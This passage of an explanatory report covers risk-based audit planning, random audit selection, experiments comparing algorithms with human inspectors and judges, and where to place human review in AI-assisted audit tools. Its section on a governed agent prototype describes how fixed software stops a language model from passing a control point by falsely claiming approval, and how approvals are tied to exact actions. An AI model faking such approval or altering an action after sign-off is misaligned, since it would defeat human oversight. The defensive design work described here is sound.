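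Five of the company's auditors compared 18 types of risk in pairs to set their weights, then rated each unit on every type. The model could select from four depths of audit. The researchers assumed that a full audit removes 90% of a unit's risk and that a small one achieves 40% of that reduction in fewer hours. These percentages are judgements, but they let the model compare a few deep audits with many shallow ones, which the basic model can't do.

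A senior audit manager set seven goals, each with a weight and a target range. One was to reduce risk, and the other six were to spend hours on areas linked to the company's risk management programme, management requests, topical issues in the industry, company strategy, the audit committee's interests and advisory work. The model minimised the weighted shortfall from these targets. It also had to include three recurring audits.

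The resulting plan had 15 audits and used 11,520 hours. When the researchers tried three other sets of goal weights, 13 audits appeared in every plan, though their depth varied. A reviewer can therefore spend less time on those 13 and more on the others.

The case also shows that a model can give risk too little weight. Its plan omitted the unit with the second-highest risk score and gave a full 800-hour audit to the unit with the second-lowest, probably because the formula adds shortfalls in risk points to shortfalls in hours without putting them on a common scale. The plan fell about 25 risk points short of the top of the range, and more than 4,000 hours short on strategy alone. With the published weights, risk reduction makes up less than 1% of the total that the model minimises. Because spending more hours improves the score on the other six goals, the formula also favours long audits,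 and 11 of the 15 in the plan were full ones. A list of excluded high-risk units would have alerted a reviewer to the problem.

Managers liked the method but did not need it yet. The chief audit executive told Wang and colleagues that it was a good way to track and explain choices, but that the team already more or less knew what it would select because most topics came from meetings with management. The researchers could not compare their plan directly with the company's own, so the case shows that the method is workable, but not whether it leads to better audits.

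Yilmaz and Ayyildiz (2026), in *Risk-based internal audit planning in banking*, worked on a larger scale, assigning 133 auditors to 1,754 branches of a Turkish bank over 20 quarters. Only senior auditors could visit the 74 high-risk branches, and no auditor could make visits in more than three of any four consecutive quarters, which left time for reports, training and rest. Auditors visited every branch exactly once in the five years, so a branch's risk affected who visited it but not how often.

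The researchers also set a minimum number of visits for each auditor. The model's efficiency score was 482.84 with a minimum of five and 486.05 with a minimum of eight, which they present as the best-performing alternative. But any plan that gives everyone at least eight visits also gives everyone at least five, so the 482.84 plan was not the best one available with a minimum of five. The solver may have stopped too early. The reported results also stay constant for minimums from 13 to 20, although 14 visits for each of 133 auditors would require 1,862 branches. Reviewers can make both checks without knowing how to program.

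### Why some hours should go to random selection

Random selection remedies the selective labels problem because it produces results for units whose scores would keep them out of the plan. The team can calculate what it gives up by selecting units at random in the same way as for any other condition.

Suppose the team reserves 100 of its 1,000 hours. The best plan for the remaining 900 is procurement and grants, worth 470, so the reserve lowers the plan's value by 40. The team then picks one of the other four units at random for a short audit. The actual reduction is somewhat less than 40, because that audit also covers some risk.

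Suppose short audits would uncover losses of 200 in IT access, nothing in treasury, 40 in payroll and 20 in travel, for a total of 260. The team draws one unit at random, with a one-in-four chance for each, so it multiplies the loss it finds by four to estimate the total. The estimate will be 800, 0, 160 or 80. None of these is close to 260, but they average exactly 260, so the estimate is unbiased. It becomes useful when the team draws many units or combines several years. It covers only losses that a short audit can detect, and it fails if a reviewer swaps the drawn unit for one that looks more interesting.

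Random selection also makes audits harder to predict. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models database alert auditing as a game against people who might misuse the data. Under the best policy it considers, auditors pick the order of checking at random, using a probability assigned to each order. If the order were fixed, an opponent who knew it could choose an action that the auditors would reach last or not at all.

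The IRS has long kept its random audits separate from those that aim to recover tax. It uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time, and to train one of its main scoring systems. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could both recover tax and estimate the tax gap.

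The researchers treated the results of random IRS audits for 2006 to 2014 as a small population in which the correct adjustment for every return was known. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. It then had to estimate the average adjustment across all the returns. The researchers repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

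Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts the adjustment for each return and groups returns with similar predictions. It gives groups with higher predictions a larger chance of selection, then picks returns at random within the chosen group. A setting controls how strongly the method favours high predictions. Because each return has a known chance of selection, the researchers can divide each result by that chance, as in the lottery above:

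estimated average = Σ(*wr*/*p*) / Σ*w*

Here *r* is the adjustment, *p* is the chance of selection, and *w* is the number of taxpayers the return represents. The upper sum covers the audited returns, and the lower sum covers all returns.

| Selection method | Underreported tax found | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
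| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for yield | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for steadier estimates | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in yield among the first four methods are within the margin of error. All four found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and fewer of their audits were of taxpayers whose returns were essentially correct.

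Henderson and colleagues regard biased estimates as unacceptable for many public purposes, although the biased method in the table was more accurate for a single year's estimate. Counting bias and spread together, the typical error is about 10% for the biased method, which audits high predictions plus some random cases, and about 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, which is unbiased. The argument for the unbiased method is that its errors tend to cancel out over the years, while a bias persists, and outside an experiment nobody knows how large it is. An internal audit team that only wants better scores may accept some bias, but a tax authority that must publish a defensible national figure has more reason to avoid it.

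The IRS has since adopted a related design. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes how the IRS began using AI models to choose returns for its research audits. For tax year 2021, the IRS selected 1,500 returns through a process that gave every return in the population some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 that were likely to need large corrections. Ten years earlier, the research sample had more than 12,000 returns. The sample now includes fewer than 500 Earned Income Tax Credit claims a year, down from more than 2,500, so estimates for that group are less certain.

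The IRS ran the old and new methods side by side for tax year 2019, then dropped the old one before evaluating the results. It wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024, but in May 2025 officials told GAO that competing priorities had halted work on a process for validating the models.

Results from ordinary audits could partly make up for the smaller sample. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) proposes using them in the selection models, and Henderson and colleagues found that such data improved predictions. But these results come from returns that already looked suspicious, so the IRS would still need random audits to learn about other returns.

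### How often to update the plan

With an annual plan, the team assesses risks once, the board approves the audits, and the auditors work through them. Departments know when to expect a visit, and the team can book specialists early. TIGTA plans its work by the year. The Trusted Professional's *TIGTA Outlines Nearly 100 IRS Audits and Evaluations for Fiscal Year 2026* reports that the agency adjusted its list for requests from Congress, earlier findings and referrals from its investigators.

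Other teams keep the annual plan but revise it every quarter, or use a rolling plan that can change at any time. The IIA requires a risk assessment at least once a year and recommends more frequent ones. *Planning for Audit Impact* (2024), from IDI, a body that supports supreme audit institutions, combines a strategic plan with annual plans and calls for flexibility in both.

Suppose the six-unit team has finished the grants audit by the end of June and has 600 hours left for IT access and treasury, which have a combined expected loss of 310. Payroll then moves to new software, which raises its probability of a serious finding from 0.10 to 0.30 and its expected loss to 180. The best use of the 600 hours is now to audit payroll, IT access and travel, which have a combined expected loss of 360. The team would switch in July if it updated its plan quarterly, or within days if it used a rolling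 plan. Under a strict annual plan, it would leave payroll until the following year.

Rolling plans can also change too easily. If treasury's estimated probability moved between 4.2% and 4.5% from week to week, the software would keep adding and removing procurement, and departments would prepare for audits that never happened. The team can prevent this by requiring a minimum gain, such as 30, before it replaces an audit. Under that rule, the team would make the payroll change, which gains 50, but not the treasury change, which gains only 4.

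A team should choose its schedule based on how quickly the units change. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so findings about a model's behaviour can be out of date before an annual plan ends. Findings about the company's governance stay current longer. For most organisations, a quarterly update is a reasonable default, with an immediate review when something important happens.

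The team should write down in advance what counts as important. The IIA's guide includes changes in operations, systems, controls and organisational culture, as well as new information from an audit in progress. The team can also use sensitivity results to set numerical triggers, such as treasury's probability falling below 4.3%, provided the change also meets the minimum gain.

Updates shouldn't change the audits that the law requires or the units that the team drew at random. Many chief audit executives also reserve hours for requests during the year, and these should be kept separate from the hours for random audits. Otherwise, an urgent request from a director will usually displace a random audit of a department that nobody is worried about.

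## Deciding whether software or auditors choose the audits

A director who asks for an urgent audit, or a reviewer who puts the roads department back in the plan, changes what the software proposed. An organisation that allows these changes assumes its people know something the software doesn't. Researchers have tested that assumption on tax inspectors, restaurant inspectors and judges, and their results at first seem to contradict one another.

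### The Senegal experiment

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited. They had some rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover, but no formula. The tax authority then let an algorithm choose about half of the annual audit programme in the participating offices. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the design.

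In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), inspectors chose firms first, without knowing the algorithm's choices. The algorithm then took the same number of firms in each tax office from the top of its ranking, and a committee removed recently audited firms and a few state-owned companies. The study registered 317 full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises, and 798 desk audits, in which one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. The desk audits included 202 firms drawn at random.

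The algorithm was a weighted checklist of discrepancies, such as declared sales lower than customs records implied, and anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. Each discrepancy added one to ten points depending on its size, and each anomaly added one point if the firm was in the most extreme tenth of its group. The researchers set the weights by judgement, giving more weight to discrepancies, and added up four years of results. They chose a formula over machine learning because inspectors could understand it and because the authority had few digitised results of past audits to train a model on.

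Bachas and colleagues (2022) report that the firms inspectors picked declared sales 53% higher on average than the firms the algorithm picked. Inspectors favoured firms with high declared sales, while the algorithm treated low declared sales as suspicious.

Inspectors carried out all the audits and could see from their lists which cases they had not chosen. The experiment did not change their pay or career incentives. Senior officials urged them to alternate between the cases they had chosen and the others, but could not enforce this.

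The latest results appear in a World Bank record by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. Audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to be carried out, detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer described the algorithm's audits as faster and less demanding of staff, so their lower cost-effectiveness presumably comes from detecting less evasion.

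Brockmeyer and colleagues consider the results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They also tested a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and estimated that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

### How 89% became 47%

The estimates have moved a long way between versions.

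| Version | Algorithm's audits carried out | Evasion they detected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Slightly less often | About the same |
| 2024 abstract | Less often | About the same |
| September 2025 | 18 points less often | 89% less |
| Early 2026 | 17 points less often | 47% less |

The 2022 version used partial data, which the researchers planned to replace with more complete audit records. The later change is harder to explain. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) first reported the 89%. The World Bank now lists the paper under the same number with an abstract that differs only in the two figures and gives no reason for the change. The Centre for Economic Policy Research edition still reports the 89%, so both versions are in circulation.

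In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a check for the World Bank, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) ran the code on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper, so the 47% is not a typing error. But rerunning the code cannot show whether the researchers chose the best way to measure the gap.

One possible cause of the revision is the treatment of audits that found nothing. Suppose inspectors complete 50 of 100 cases they chose and 33 of 100 that the algorithm chose. Each completed audit finds 10 million CFA francs, and every other case counts as zero. On plain averages, the algorithm's cases detect 34% less. Economists often replace such amounts with their arcsinh, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also accepts zero, and then convert the difference back into a percentage. Here the answer depends on the unit:

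In francs: exp(−0.17 × arcsinh(10,000,000)) − 1 = −94%

In millions of francs: exp(−0.17 × arcsinh(10)) − 1 = −40%

The 2018 registration planned to use plain amounts, logarithms and arcsinh. The researchers may have switched between them, but they may equally have corrected the data. Because they had this choice, the gap in completed audits, which hardly changed in the last revision, is firmer evidence than either percentage.

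In this example, every completed audit found the same amount, so the algorithm's choices were as good as the inspectors' and the whole gap came from audits that nobody carried out.

### Restaurant inspections and bail decisions

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in Boston's inspections department that compared a simple and a more sophisticated algorithm for ranking restaurants by their likely health violations. Both algorithms predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did. However, the inspectors kept the authority to decide where to go, and they overrode the rankings, partly to serve the department's other aims, often enough that its decisions did not improve. The researchers also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority.

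Bail decisions provide evidence on individual reviewers. In parts of the United States, an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge may override it. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime, which is the selective labels problem again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Since strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, the outcomes of those released by lenient judges helped to estimate what would have happened to those detained by strict judges.

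Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all the judges would have hidden. These judges seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

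### Why the results differ

The Senegalese algorithm had poor data, with records from customs, the treasury or trading partners for only about 28% of taxpayers. In preliminary results from 2022, the algorithm's cases were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion where such records existed, and less likely where they did not. Better data may therefore favor the algorithm. Czajka, Sarr and Stein found in *Fraud Detection Under Limited State Capacity* that collecting information about suppliers from the large firms they trade with was a cost-efficient way to detect evasion in Senegal.

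Another experiment in the same country favoured software. Officials in Dakar had taken a digital census of properties. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared valuations that relied to different degrees on officials and algorithms with benchmark values from professional assessors. Fully rule-based valuation did better than methods that mixed the two, and it treated similar properties more alike. Officials had less to add because valuing a building from its recorded features is a narrower task than finding a firm that hides its income.

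Private information matters most when no database holds the relevant facts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied an environmental enforcement agency in Peru, where managers normally assign cases to analysts. When an automated system assigned the cases, the share finished on time fell by 5 percentage points, because managers had been matching complex cases with experienced analysts. Suggested completion dates, which left the analysts in charge, raised the share by about 4 points. An office may therefore do well to automate either the choice of audits or the choice of auditors, but not both.

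Some overrides look bad only because a study measures one goal. An inspector who passes over the riskiest restaurant to visit one that is overdue for inspection will find fewer violations, possibly for a good reason. Henderson and colleagues list several competing goals for tax audits, including sparing honest taxpayers and spreading audits fairly, and their test left out deterrence. When a goal is legitimate and recurring, planners should add it to the planning model as a condition. The software can then calculate how much meeting it reduces other results, as it did for the payroll and travel audits, and reviewers don't have to pursue the goal through unexplained overrides.

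The Senegal results also depend on the inspectors who carried out the audits. An inspector who never starts an audit the algorithm selected has in effect overridden the selection, though no form records it. Planned audits of larger firms were more likely to take place, but even among firms of similar size, inspectors in the 2022 data mostly started fewer of the algorithm's cases than of their own. They may have recognised hopeless cases or simply preferred their own. Bail decisions are easier to interpret in this respect, because whether a released defendant returns to court doesn't depend on how hard the judge works.

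The random desk audits could help to distinguish poor selection by the algorithm from reluctance among inspectors. Inspectors' lists labelled both the random cases and the algorithm's cases "New methods", so inspectors could not tell them apart. If audits of the algorithm's cases found much more evasion than audits of the random ones, the score would contain useful information, even though audits of the inspectors' own cases found more still.

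The experiment in Senegal compared firms chosen by inspectors with firms chosen by an algorithm. Inspectors were not asked to improve on the algorithm's ranking, so the experiment can't show whether a combined method would work better than either alone. Some inspectors did receive the algorithm's warning signs or data for their desk audits, but only after the firms had been selected. In the 2022 results, this made them more likely to start an audit but did not significantly increase what they found. Only 16 of the 317 full audits were of firms chosen by both inspectors and the algorithm. Each may have used information the other lacked, but the algorithm's additional firms may also have been mostly poor choices.

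### Four ways to divide the authority

Under an advice-only rule, auditors see the scores and choose freely. This suits a new tool, or one with data as limited as Senegal's, because a bad score does little damage when auditors can ignore it. The drawback is that better predictions may not improve decisions, as happened in the Boston department. An organisation that keeps this rule for years may never find out whether its tool is any good.

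When overrides require a stated reason, the tool's proposal is the default, and a reviewer who departs from it has to write down why. An auditor can check a reason such as "the department extends contracts instead of holding tenders", but not "professional judgement". Requiring a checkable reason takes a few minutes and discourages overrides based on a vague feeling. It also discourages some good ones, since an experienced auditor may sense a problem before being able to describe it. For most internal and public-sector teams, this arrangement is the most sensible starting point because it preserves what people know and leaves a record to learn from.

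If the number of overrides is limited, reviewers must decide which ones matter most. Suppose a reviewer wants eight changes to a plan, and their effects on the losses found, in thousands of euros, are +90, +60, +30, +10, −10, −20, −40 and −60. Making all eight changes adds 60. With a limit of three, a reviewer who can tell which changes are strongest adds 180. One who can't, and in effect picks three at random, adds 22.5 on average, which is less than with no limit. A limit therefore helps only if reviewers' confidence is a fair guide to their accuracy, or if their overrides do harm on average, in which case it reduces the damage.

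The bail results suggest giving reviewers different limits, since a uniform limit would restrict the best tenth of them as much as everyone else. Correcting false data, such as accounts from the wrong year, should not count towards any limit.

In a split programme, the tool selects some of the audits, auditors select others, and the remainder are drawn at random. Bachas and colleagues cite older figures for the United Kingdom, where officials chose 55% of tax audits at their discretion, 35% were based on risk scores and 10% were random. A split protects the plan if either the tool or the auditors fail completely, and it allows their results to be compared every year. However, it doesn't combine the tool's information with the auditors' knowledge on the same case, and auditors may neglect the audits the tool selects, as they seem to have done in Senegal.

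Average results alone are not enough to decide how an office should split its audits between auditors and the tool. Suppose auditors choose 100 cases, of which the first 50 find €40,000 each and the last 50 only €5,000 each, while the tool's 100 cases find €15,000 each. The auditors' average is higher, at €22,500, but the office would find more by replacing the auditors' last 50 cases with 50 more from the tool, provided these were about as good as the tool's first 100. A large tax authority has enough cases for this comparison, but a team with 15 audits a year does not.

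### How to test whether overrides add value

A reviewer usually replaces the unit at the bottom of the tool's proposed list, so it is fair to compare the reviewer's addition with that unit. The replaced unit normally goes unaudited, as in the roads case. Comparing reviewers' additions with the tool's choices as a whole is unfair to either the tool or the reviewer, depending on the plan.

An office can use a random draw to compare its reviewers' choices with the software's. When a reviewer wants to replace a unit the software selected, the reviewer records both units and the reason, and the draw decides which one the team audits. Urgent cases can be exempt if the reviewer declares them before the draw. The auditors who do the fieldwork should not know whether the software or the reviewer chose the unit, because they may work harder on a colleague's suggestion. The office then compares the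 two sets of audits on losses found per audit hour and on any other goal it set beforehand.

Suppose the office does this for 40 proposed swaps. The 20 units that reviewers wanted produce eight serious findings, and the 20 that the tool wanted produce five. The reviewers' rate is 15 percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference is also about 15 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 40% and 25%, the office would need about 150 audits on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

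Small teams with too few findings to compare can pool results with similar organisations. They can also check whether reviewers' reasons for swapping audits were true. If a reviewer added a department because they suspected it of extending contracts illegally, the audit will show whether it was. A run of false reasons is a warning, although a true reason doesn't prove that the swap was worthwhile.

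Judging individual reviewers takes more care, because some will do well by luck. If 50 reviewers each made 20 swaps, and each swap had only an even chance of beating the tool's choice, about three reviewers would win 14 or more. Before giving reviewers with such records more authority, the office should check whether they stay ahead on new cases.

These draws test only the changes that reviewers propose. To test whether the review as a whole is worthwhile, a large authority could randomly choose some of its offices to follow the tool's plan without review for a year, then compare their results with those of the other offices. All offices would still carry out legally required audits and correct known data errors.

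## Placing human review points in the workflow

Reviewers can use their authority to change an audit plan only if the software pauses while the plan can still change. Someone therefore has to decide where the software pauses, who reviews the work and what that person sees.

### The layers of the system

A typical system has five layers: data, models, workflow, the reviewer's screen and a log. An error in one layer can be invisible in the next, as the state audit office's tool for purchasing departments shows.

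The data layer collects records from other systems and puts them into a common form. It loads tender records, matches supplier names and turns scanned contracts into text. The roads department's score was wrong because nobody had connected the contract extensions to this layer. A reviewer who sees only finished scores will struggle to notice a missing source, so someone should check the list of sources early, along with the dates and number of records from each.

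The model layer turns the data into scores, ratings or text. It may combine a predictive model with language models that search, summarise or criticise. The FRC warns that a small error in one component can grow as it passes through others, and that information can become distorted even when every component works properly. A chain of five steps that are each right 98% of the time, with independent errors, is right about 90% of the time.

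The workflow layer controls the order of the steps, which tools a model may use, what happens after an error and when the work stops for human review. In an agentic system, a language model may plan some of the steps itself. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the system may repeatedly compress the original instruction, which can change its meaning. "Find departments that avoid competition" could become "find departments with irregular tenders", which would leave out roads again. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the result with the original instruction.

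The rules for stopping are safer in ordinary software than in a language model. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that builds dashboards from a company's data. Its language model proposes one action at a time, and fixed software checks the proposal, asks for approval where necessary, runs the action and records it. The software looks for approval in its own records, so the model can't get past a control point by writing that somebody has agreed.

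The reviewer's screen shows the proposal, the inputs behind it and the units it leaves out. It should also link each statement to the passage that supports it, so the reviewer can check a claim about a contract with one click instead of searching through forty pages.

The log records which data and which version of the model produced the output, what the reviewer decided and why. In the prototype, a failed approval check stops the work, but a logging failure does not. That may suit a dashboard builder, but an audit tool should stop in both cases, because nobody can later examine a decision that was not recorded.

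### Four places to put the review

Suppose a tool checks 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each payment. The tool catches 90% of the wrong payments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the reviewer recognises every error they see.

| What people review | Review time | Wrong payments they see |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 3,333 hours | 100 |
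| Flagged payments only | 195 hours | 90 |
| Whole steps, at control points | Depends on the number of stops | Mainly errors that affect many payments |
| A random 300 payments, afterwards | 100 hours | About 3 |

Auditors can rarely review every payment, but they can sometimes review every auditable unit. The state audit office could review the scores of all 200 purchasing departments in 67 hours, at 20 minutes per department. An office that can do this has little reason to use a tool to select which scores a person reads.

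At a control point, the reviewer usually examines a whole step, such as the list of data sources or the weights in the scoring formula. A wrong weight affects all 200 departments, and a reviewer may not recognise it in any single score. The FRC lists possible triggers for a control point: an intermediate result is ready, the system is about to take a certain kind of action, or a set amount of time or activity has passed. With early control points, the system has fewer steps to repeat after a correction.

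Sampling decisions afterwards measures the tool's error rate but corrects few errors. The sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong payment, but it leaves about 97 of the 100 wrong payments uncorrected. Sampling works best for decisions the organisation can easily reverse. It is a poor substitute for approval before a tax authority sends audit letters, because a taxpayer may already have paid an adviser by the time anyone finds the mistake.

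Most audit teams need control points for the data, the scoring method and the final plan. They also need to review flagged items between those points and check a random sample of the items the tool did not flag.

### The arithmetic of flags

The 195 hours in the table come from these steps:

Correct flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False flags: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

All flags: 90 + 495 = 585

Share of flags that are real: 90 / 585 = 15%

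Review time: 585 × 20 minutes = 195 hours

If 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong, and a tool catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 5% of the correct payments, more than five out of six flags will be false. If only 10 payments were wrong, the same tool would produce about 508 flags, of which 9 would be real. The reviewer would then have to open about 56 flags for each error found, which makes it harder to stay alert.

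The team could set the tool to flag fewer payments. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80 errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct payments. It produces 278 flags and saves 102 hours of review, but misses ten more errors. The looser setting therefore takes about ten hours of review for each extra error it catches, although its average is just over two hours per error. The team should compare the ten hours, not the average, with the cost of a missed error.

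Even the looser setting leaves ten errors among the 9,415 unflagged payments. A random check of 300 of these payments has only about a 28% chance of finding at least one of them. To raise the chance to 95%, reviewers would have to check about 2,440 payments, which would take more than 800 hours.

A clean check is also weak evidence that the tool misses few errors. If the tool had missed 90 errors instead of ten, a check of 300 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The results are more useful when the team combines them. If 10,000 new payments arrive each month and the tool misses ten errors each time, a monthly check of 300 has a 98% chance of finding at least one within a year. Any error found also shows the team what kind of payment the tool overlooks.

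### The Financial Reporting Council's guidance

The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026. It was the first from any audit regulator on these tools, according to ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). The FRC developed the guidance with a working group that included eight audit firms, according to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, and wrote it mainly for the central teams that build firms' tools. The audit firm and the partner in charge of each audit remain fully responsible for its quality.

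The guidance covers three kinds of risk to audit quality.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool's output is wrong or incomplete | A tool evaluates controls one at a time and overlooks a weakness they share |
| Misuse of output | The output is sound, but the auditor misreads it or uses it wrongly | An auditor treats a summary of the leases in some contracts as a summary of everything in them |
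| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's own method permits a use that fails auditing standards | A firm overstates how much a light check of every item proves |

Deficient output gets the most attention. A language model can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly, or contradict itself. Other components can also fail, for example by misreading a scanned page. People also cause deficient output when they give vague instructions, upload an outdated memo, or let the system continue past a control point without understanding the task.

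The FRC groups the ways to reduce this risk into four kinds of mitigation.

The first is system design and development. Designers can divide a large task into smaller ones, leave arithmetic to a calculator, require a source for each statement and use fixed rules to reject implausible outputs.

Certification means testing a tool for a particular use before its release. The tests should include ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases that target known weaknesses. A firm may recertify the tool after an update, a new use, a change in auditing standards or a series of errors. If the firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often still carry out all the usual procedures while using it.

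Staff training and governance cover when auditors may use a tool, how they should instruct it and who may change its settings. Using instructions from a tested library reduces risk but makes the tool less flexible.

The last mitigation is human review and oversight. The FRC uses "review" for checking final outputs and "oversight" for checking, at control points, what an agentic system does along the way. Reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a mistake, and for some tasks they should form their own view to compare with the output. That expertise may become scarcer. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan in *Audit's not so secret agents* that junior staff will increasingly judge a machine's findings instead of doing the procedures that used to train them.

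A firm can do less of one mitigation if it does more of another. Good test results and trained staff may justify a lighter review. If auditors write their own instructions, central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and the review may have to be more thorough. The FRC also accepts that an imperfect tool can be the better choice. For example, if testing a sample of contracts misses a material misstatement 20% of the time, a firm may reasonably choose a tool that reads every contract and misses it 10% of the time, counting the tool's own errors.

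To address misuse, the FRC recommends training, review by other team members and outputs that show what they are based on. To address non-compliant methodology, it wants the people who write the firm's audit methods to work with the people who build its tools.

### The two examples in the guidance

The FRC's two invented examples place the human review quite differently.

In one example, a language model summarises a company's board minutes so that auditors can look for risks. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. It is instructed to include a matter when in doubt and to cite the passage behind each statement. The auditor must still read the minutes and look more closely at cited passages that are surprising or affect the risk assessment. The firm in the example considered a more complex tool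 that might have made this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

The tool therefore saves little reading time, but it may help the auditor notice a theme they would otherwise have missed. Because the auditor reads everything, the firm can tolerate more errors in the summary.

In the other example, a tool selects contracts for an auditor to test when checking a company's revenue. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as bonuses or refunds, and evaluates the less obvious ones. A separate component calculates a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold. The auditor also checks whether the selection fits what they know about the company, and the tool passes unclear cases to a person, but nobody reviews the tool's classification of every contract.

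This design depends heavily on certification. The firm tests extraction and evaluation separately, tries contracts from different sectors and includes deliberately ambiguous cases to see whether the model flags them for human help. The design can still miss a risky contract that gets a low score. To catch such contracts, the example relies on auditors noticing signs of trouble in them while testing the selected ones. Testing a random sample of low-scoring contracts would be more reliable, since their problems may leave no trace in the high-scoring ones.

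Practitioners told ICAEW that the FRC's guidance was useful but incomplete. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, objected that automation bias got only one paragraph. The guidance does mention automation bias in several places, but it doesn't describe a strategy for avoiding it. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, since most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, noted that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes.

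### When to escalate a decision

Escalation means passing a decision to a person, or to a more senior one. The contract tool escalates when the model is uncertain, but uncertainty alone is a poor trigger. A team also needs to consider the stakes, and can combine the two in a simple rule:

escalate if probability of error × cost of error > cost of review

Suppose a 20-minute review costs €30, at €90 an hour, and an error would lose the full amount of a payment. If a tool's output is 95% likely to be correct for a €200 payment, the expected loss is €10, so a review is not worth its cost. At 99% for a €50,000 payment, the expected loss rises to €500, which justifies a review. Some harms, such as wrongly accusing a taxpayer, are hard to express in money, so it is simpler to require a person's approval every time a decision risks one.

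If the tool sends a case to a human reviewer only when it reports low confidence, reviewers won't see the mistakes it reports with high confidence. Language models can sound confident when they are wrong, so the team should also use triggers that don't depend on the model's own estimate, such as a missing record, a large amount or disagreement between two models.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a scoring system for the actions of AI agents. The system rates an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, such as privacy and fairness, then takes a weighted average and converts it to a scale of 0 to 100. With the paper's sample thresholds, it automatically approves actions that score below 30, adds safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and escalates anything higher to a person.

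An average can hide one serious risk. Suppose an action scores 1.0 for privacy and 0.1 on four other dimensions, all with equal weight:

(1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 × 100 = 28

The sample thresholds would approve it automatically, although its privacy risk is the highest the scale allows. Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how concentrated the risk is, and they recommend a targeted review when a low average hides a few high scores. Here the concentration score is 72 out of 100. A team using such a system should also use this score to trigger a review, or escalate whenever any single dimension passes a limit.

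### Approving one exact action

Approval can also fail because the action changes after the reviewer agrees to it. A reviewer might approve a request for March payroll records, and the system might then expand the request to cover the whole year.

Wu and colleagues prevent this by tying each approval to one exact action. Their software calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from the tool's name and the details of the request, then calculates it again before running the action. If the database query or date range has changed, the codes no longer match and the system must ask for new approval. The software protects finished dashboards the same way, so a new version has to pass its checks again.

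If a reviewer approves an audit plan covering 20 departments and the software later replaces one, the audit office could treat the approval as no longer valid. The screen should then show only the change, so that the reviewer doesn't have to read the whole plan again.

The prototype handled all ten faults that the researchers staged, including changed details after approval, without taking any unapproved action outside the system. But an approved action can still be incorrect. All four database queries in the main test ran and met the criteria for meaning, yet two returned columns that did not match the specification. The tests were small. They show that the prototype blocks unapproved actions, but because no users took part, they do not show whether reviewers read what they approve.

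### Systems already in use

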